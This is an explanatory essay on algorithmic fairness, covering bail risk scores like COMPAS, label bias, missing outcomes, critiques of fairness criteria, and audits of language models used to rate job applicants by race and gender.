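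The general condition compares two correlations. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, Z the extra predictor and X everything else in the model. If the model's estimate is linear in Z, leaving Z out gives predictions of Y that are at least as accurate whenever

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

This means that among people who are otherwise alike, those with more of Z have the recorded outcome more often and the true outcome less often, or the reverse. If the recorded outcome differs from the true outcome only by independent noise, the usual advice to use more information holds.

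Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried this on 25,918 people whom police in a large American county had arrested for a felony between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and the number of past arrests, and another added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The data included real rearrests, but nobody knows who reoffended, so the researchers simulated that under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted simulated crime better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, while the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The data can't show which assumption is true, so the exercise leaves open whether a real court should drop neighbourhood from its model.

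Their second case is more conclusive, because it includes a measure of what officials care about. US health systems use a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care. It predicts medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues found in 2019 that black patients were less likely to get a place than equally sick white patients, because unequal access to care keeps spending on them lower. When they predicted a more direct measure of need instead of spending, the selection became more accurate and more equal.

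Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the same data to see what a hospital could do if spending was the only outcome it could train a model to predict. They compared a model with 150 predictors, including past costs and demographic details, with a smaller one that used 128 predictors of current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model chose had at least three chronic diseases the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of these patients and enrolled more black patients.

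The health case weakens any general claim that fairness requires sacrificing other goals, because a better label removed part of the conflict between them. It is also consistent with the 2017 paper, in which Feller and his coauthors asked officials to consider how well risk scores capture the costs and benefits that matter. But the advice to collect more data has to change, because better measurement of the outcome is plainly valuable, while more predictors may not be. Measuring the outcome is harder for courts, since a hospital can count a patient's illnesses but nobody has a full record of crime.

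### What about people whose outcomes nobody sees?

Even perfect policing would leave the data incomplete, because a court can't observe what detained people would have done if it had released them. The 2017 paper's two-year measure of violent rearrest therefore counted only time outside custody. Corbett-Davies and Goel considered this kind of measure reasonable but inexact, partly because time in jail may make someone more likely to offend.

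The data can mislead when judges act on things the records omit. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12 of those (20%) reoffend. She detains the other 40 because of how they behaved in court, and 35% of them would have reoffended if released. The true risk for all 100 is then 26%, but a model trained on the released defendants will estimate it at 20%. If the cutoff for detention is 25%, the algorithm would mistakenly release all 100. If judges pick up such signs more readily in one racial group than in another, the error will also differ by race.

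*Bayesian Sensitivity Analysis for Offline Policy Evaluation* (2020), which Feller wrote with Jongbin Jung, Ravi Shroff and Goel, offers a way to measure how much such hidden information could matter. The analyst supposes that an unrecorded factor influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later conduct, varies the strength of each influence, and recalculates the expected results of a new policy each time. In the example, if the detained defendants' risk could lie anywhere between 20% and 35%, the risk for the whole group lies between 20% and 26%, and the case for release depends on where in that range the true figure falls. Feller and his coauthors applied the method to judges' choice between requiring bail and releasing people without payment. It shows whether a conclusion would hold under a plausible amount of hidden information, though it can't identify the correct value.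 The 2017 cost estimates did not include such a check.

Corbett-Davies and Goel noted that human decisions vary a good deal at random, which researchers can also exploit. If a strict judge and a lenient judge receive similar cases by chance, the behavior of people whom only the lenient judge would release gives some indication of how the strict judge's detainees would have behaved.

Missing outcomes also affect the error rates on which ProPublica based its charge. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) finds that when data represent the population accurately but reflect real disparities, equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign that a model is fair, much as the 2017 paper had argued about false positive rates. When some people are missing from the data for reasons connected with the decision, comparing performance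 across groups may be invalid. Testing whether group membership still matters once other variables are held constant is more careful, but it may be invalid too. Researchers using either method have to state an assumption about how people came to be in the data, which for bail means an assumption about why judges released some defendants and jailed others.

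## If no fairness criterion settles the matter, what should guide decisions?

The 2017 paper described a tradeoff between public safety and several measures of fairness, and left policymakers to choose the balance. Two of its authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel, later argued in the 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the measures themselves were flawed. They wrote that the impossibility theorems mainly expose conflicts among "problematic fairness criteria" and do not set a deeper limit on fair algorithms. On that view, a court that fails to equalise false positive rates may have lost nothing of value. They thanked Feller for his comments, but he was not a co-author.

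### Judging policies by their consequences

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that officials should estimate each person's risk as accurately as they can and then choose a policy by its effects on people. Rules that sound fair can make this harder. COMPAS scores ignore sex, for example, but in Broward County about 55% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with 65% of men. Women with a seven were about as risky as men with a five, so a judge who relies on the score alone is stricter with women than with equally risky men. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women, and its Supreme Court accepted the practice in 2016.

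Corbett-Davies, Goel and three new co-authors published a much longer version in 2023. One of its examples is diabetes screening, where they follow medical advice to test anyone whose risk is at least 1.5%. Below that level, the trouble of a test outweighs the likely benefit. Under this rule, doctors would test 81% of Asian American adults and 69% of white adults. To test 75% of each group, they would have to raise the cutoff to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white patients would take a test that was more trouble than it was likely worth. Nobody would gain in return, because tests are not scarce.

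Most disputes about fairness involve scarce resources or competing goals. For these cases, the 2023 version relies on Pareto dominance. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if officials could adopt another one that everyone involved would prefer, however they weigh the goals. The paper's example uses the hospital data in which medical spending had proved a poor stand-in for medical need. It involves a hypothetical extra-care programme with room for about 1,000 of nearly 50,000 patients, and a model that predicts who will have high medical costs.

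If the programme enrols the patients most likely to have high costs, 758 of those enrolled do have high costs and 205 are black. If it must also have equal false negative rates, meaning that it misses the same share of high-cost patients in each racial group, those numbers fall to 747 and 113. Black patients in these data have high costs more often, so the unconstrained rule misses a smaller share of high-cost black patients than of high-cost white patients. To equalise the shares, the programme has to raise the enrolment threshold for black patients and lower it for white patients.

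The result depends on officials wanting to enrol more high-cost patients and more black patients, on the number of places being fixed, and on which group has higher costs. Among women aged 25 to 34, black patients had lower costs than white patients, and the same criterion increased the number of black patients enrolled, so it involved an ordinary tradeoff. Corbett-Davies and Goel replied that there is no particular reason to choose the policy with equal error rates over other reasonable compromises. That is true, but it is a weaker objection than the claim that the criterion harms the people it was meant to help.

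Bail resembles the case of the younger women, since equal false positive rates would keep some black defendants out of jail but lead to more violent crime. The 2018 version gives the partial answer that most victims of violent crime know their attacker, so much of the additional crime would fall on the defendants' own communities. That makes the criterion less attractive, but some people in those communities may still accept the risk in exchange for fewer wrongful detentions.

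The paper's theorems have a similar limit. Suppose a college with a fixed number of places wants more graduates and more students from a disadvantaged group. However it weighs these goals, it should admit the applicants most likely to graduate within each group, so an efficient policy sets one cutoff for each group. Since the college must fill its places exactly, choosing one cutoff determines the other. Requiring equal admission rates would fix both cutoffs, but the resulting policy may still be efficient.

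A stricter criterion, counterfactual equalized odds, requires the college to admit equal shares of each group among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and equal shares among those who would not. Using one cutoff for each group can almost never meet both requirements and also fill the places. The college must therefore reject some applicants while admitting weaker ones from the same group, and it could do better on both goals by dropping the criterion. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proved this for several criteria that depend on what would have happened under a different decision, or if the applicant had belonged to another race. In the 2023 version's simulation of a million applicants, two of these criteria allowed only a lottery that gave everyone the same chance of admission.

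Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover statistical parity or equal false positive rates, which are two of the three criteria in the 2017 paper. The abstract's claim that fairness definitions "typically" lead to strongly dominated policies is therefore too broad for the COMPAS dispute, where the earlier language of tradeoffs fits better.

The theorem also does not rule out better criteria. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) accepts the case against the existing criteria and proposes a measure based on how each group's graduation rate would differ if the college did not exist. Many efficient admissions policies satisfy it perfectly, which answers the objection about waste, but the college must still choose among those policies on other grounds.

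Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, including Goel, suggest in *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023) that officials consult the public when making that choice. They also advise officials to check calibration, choose the predicted outcome carefully and collect suitable training data. Their example is a programme of free rides to court, since Americans who miss a hearing often end up in jail. In an imagined city with equal numbers of black and white defendants, the black defendants live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $10,000, the most efficient plan increases court attendance by 730 people and gives black residents about 30% of the rides. An equal split increases attendance by 710.

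Only 19% of the 144 Americans whom Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed chose the most efficient plan. The most common choice was the equal split, which in this city is the same as the formal criterion of statistical parity, but respondents chose it after seeing that it meant 20 fewer court appearances. The survey shows that people can weigh such tradeoffs when someone presents them clearly, but it doesn't settle whose preferences should count, which the researchers admit is a difficult question.

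They also grant that someone may defend a fairness rule as right in itself, whatever its results, and ask only that its defenders acknowledge its downsides. Even people who care only about results must make judgements that data can't supply. The 2018 version cites Aziz Huq, Feller's co-author in 2017, on the possibility that jailing black defendants does more social harm than jailing white ones. If so, an analysis of consequences could support different cutoffs by race. The 2023 version makes a similar point about single parents, whose detention also harms their children. The risk estimate is the same in either case, and the authors advise keeping the work of estimating risk separate from the decision about what to do.

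### Changing what surrounds the decision

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that all of this starts too late. He argues that the dilemma arises because researchers study one decision in isolation. A college that holds every applicant to the same academic standard treats like cases alike but passes on the effects of unequal schooling. Green proposes that reformers reduce both the inequalities people bring to a decision and the harm to those it goes against.

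He counts the 2017 paper among the works that defended COMPAS by Northpointe's standard, but this omits that Feller and his co-authors had proposed reforms of Green's second kind. In 2016 they suggested ending money bail, which keeps people in jail when they cannot pay. In 2017 they suggested raising the cutoff so that courts detain fewer people, and supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them.

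An invented example shows how much a higher cutoff can achieve. Each group has 100 defendants, with these risks of offending:

| Risk | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 10 |
| 30% | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | 40 | 60 |

At a cutoff of 30%, the court jails 36 of the 72 people in group A who would not offend, and 26 of the 80 in group B. Raising the cutoff to 50% reduces those numbers to 15 and 5, but the court also releases 18 more people who would offend. The ratio of group A's false positive rate to group B's rises from about 1.5 to more than 3. A higher cutoff therefore reduces the total burden but can leave it less evenly shared. Supervision leaves the error rates unchanged but makes each error less harmful.

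Neither reform changes why the groups' risks differ, so this part of Green's objection still applies. If jail makes people lose their jobs and become more likely to offend later, a policy that detains more of one group could widen the gap in base rates. The 2017 method would not measure this harm because it counted only immediate effects.

Green's claim that there is a way out of the conflict between fairness criteria is harder to accept. The inequalities behind unequal base rates could take decades to undo, and even equal base rates don't guarantee equal error rates. Milder consequences make the conflict less important but don't remove it. Meanwhile, judges have to decide every day whom to release, and they need some rule for doing it.

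### Designing the institution

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, now thinks the field has focused on the wrong thing. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. People could still object to jailing someone for a crime that has not happened, or to a score that a defendant can't understand or challenge.

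Narayanan's second example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders check whether its scores predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that analyses videos of applicants, the same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. A tool like that could treat every race equally and still be worthless. He calls fairness work on such products "a bandage for a bandage", because the software already covers up a hiring process that doesn't work.

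Narayanan would ask "How should we design algorithmic bureaucracies?" instead of whether an algorithm is fair. Researchers would give up mathematically precise definitions of fairness and study the whole organisation, including its staff and appeals process, using empirical social science. He points to the Netherlands, where the government resigned in 2021 after a scandal over an automated system used to accuse people of welfare fraud. In such cases, agencies often relied on flawed data and gave people no chance to appeal.

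The formula in the 2017 framework omits a defendant's chance to correct a false record, so a court could apply the best possible cutoff and still deny everyone a hearing.

But giving up precise definitions would also create problems. Suppose researchers want to know whether an appeals process serves black and white defendants equally well. They have to decide whether to compare all defendants, only those who appeal, or only those whose scores were wrong. If one group has more wrong scores, equal rates of successful appeal would suggest a problem. The same questions arose over false positive rates, and vaguer terms would make them harder to see.

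Narayanan regards error rates as useful warning signs, provided nobody treats them as constraints that a system must satisfy. He also credits public pressure over discrimination with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased CV screener. He concedes that it is hard to test whether small repairs delay larger reforms. His case for studying institutions is strong, but much of that study would require the measurements he wants to give less weight. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who usually disagree with the field's institutional critics, also recommend randomised trials of how algorithms work in practice.

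### Testing each use separately

Narayanan's essay is about systems built to make a particular decision. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues, including Feller, consider general-purpose models that the same person might use to write an email, screen a CV or ask about a medical symptom. They argue that fairness, "even on a single nontrivial metric, is intractable" for such a model. This claim is stronger than the theorems about COMPAS, under which a system can satisfy any one criterion as long as it gives up others.

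Their first reason is that sensitive information is hard to hide from a language model. A bank can delete the gender column from its records, but a language model learns from ordinary prose. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Alice, who had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Without her origin, the sentence no longer explains why the trip was easy. Models can also guess a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. Removing sensitive information everywhere would also damage some uses in order to protect others, because information that should not affect a loan may be essential to a diagnosis.

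A deeper problem is that general-purpose models have no fixed population. A false positive rate always describes a particular set of people. A county can test a risk score on its own defendants, though the result may not hold in the next county. Nobody can list the people a general-purpose model will be used on, and its training text is not a table of individuals with known outcomes. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and others that no useful model can be fair across all the populations it might be applied to.

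Finally, a system can be unfair even if each of its parts is fair. Suppose two hiring tests each pass 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. If the same 50 men pass both tests but only 25 women pass both, an employer who requires both will accept twice as many men as women. Products built on language models often chain several models in this way.

These arguments establish that nobody can certify a model as fair for every use, but not that a model must fail a given criterion in a particular use, where an auditor can specify the people and the outcome. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their claims "were not developed mathematically" and that a formal analysis would depend on its assumptions. They also leave open how close a model could come to satisfying a criterion in practice, and whether someone will devise a better framework for such systems. Their claim of impossibility therefore has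 weaker support than the impossibility results for risk scores, which Kleinberg, Chouldechova and others proved.

Their remedies fit the narrower conclusion. They want developers to share data on how people use their models, and evaluators to examine specific uses with the people affected. Because there are too many uses to examine by hand, they also propose using AI systems to help with the testing, but warn that these systems may have the same blind spots as the models they check.

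*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, two of Feller's 2017 co-authors (Goel and Huq) and another colleague, shows what a test of one use can achieve. Gaebler and colleagues obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a CV and a video interview. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by changing the applicant's name, title and pronouns. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated each applicant from 1 to 5.

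The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. Because the applications were otherwise alike, differences in qualifications could not explain these gaps. The researchers ran further tests on one of the models, GPT-3.5, and the pattern persisted when they reworded the instructions, when they told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, and when they replaced the Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

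So an auditor can measure one kind of unequal treatment in one task. But the result is hard to generalize. Gaebler and colleagues note that other studies of language models found disparities in the opposite direction, and developers have since replaced the models the team tested. The experiment also didn't check whether the highest-rated applicants would make the best teachers, which is the question Narayanan wants vendors to answer.

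A model could pass an audit that only swaps names and still discriminate, because the audit would miss any bias that works through other clues to race and gender. When the researchers removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the models could still infer race and gender from what was left, and the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed.

An audit's effect depends on the law and the employer. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, but employers decide whether the rule applies to them, and the law does not require them to act on a disparity. Only 19 audits appeared in the first six months.
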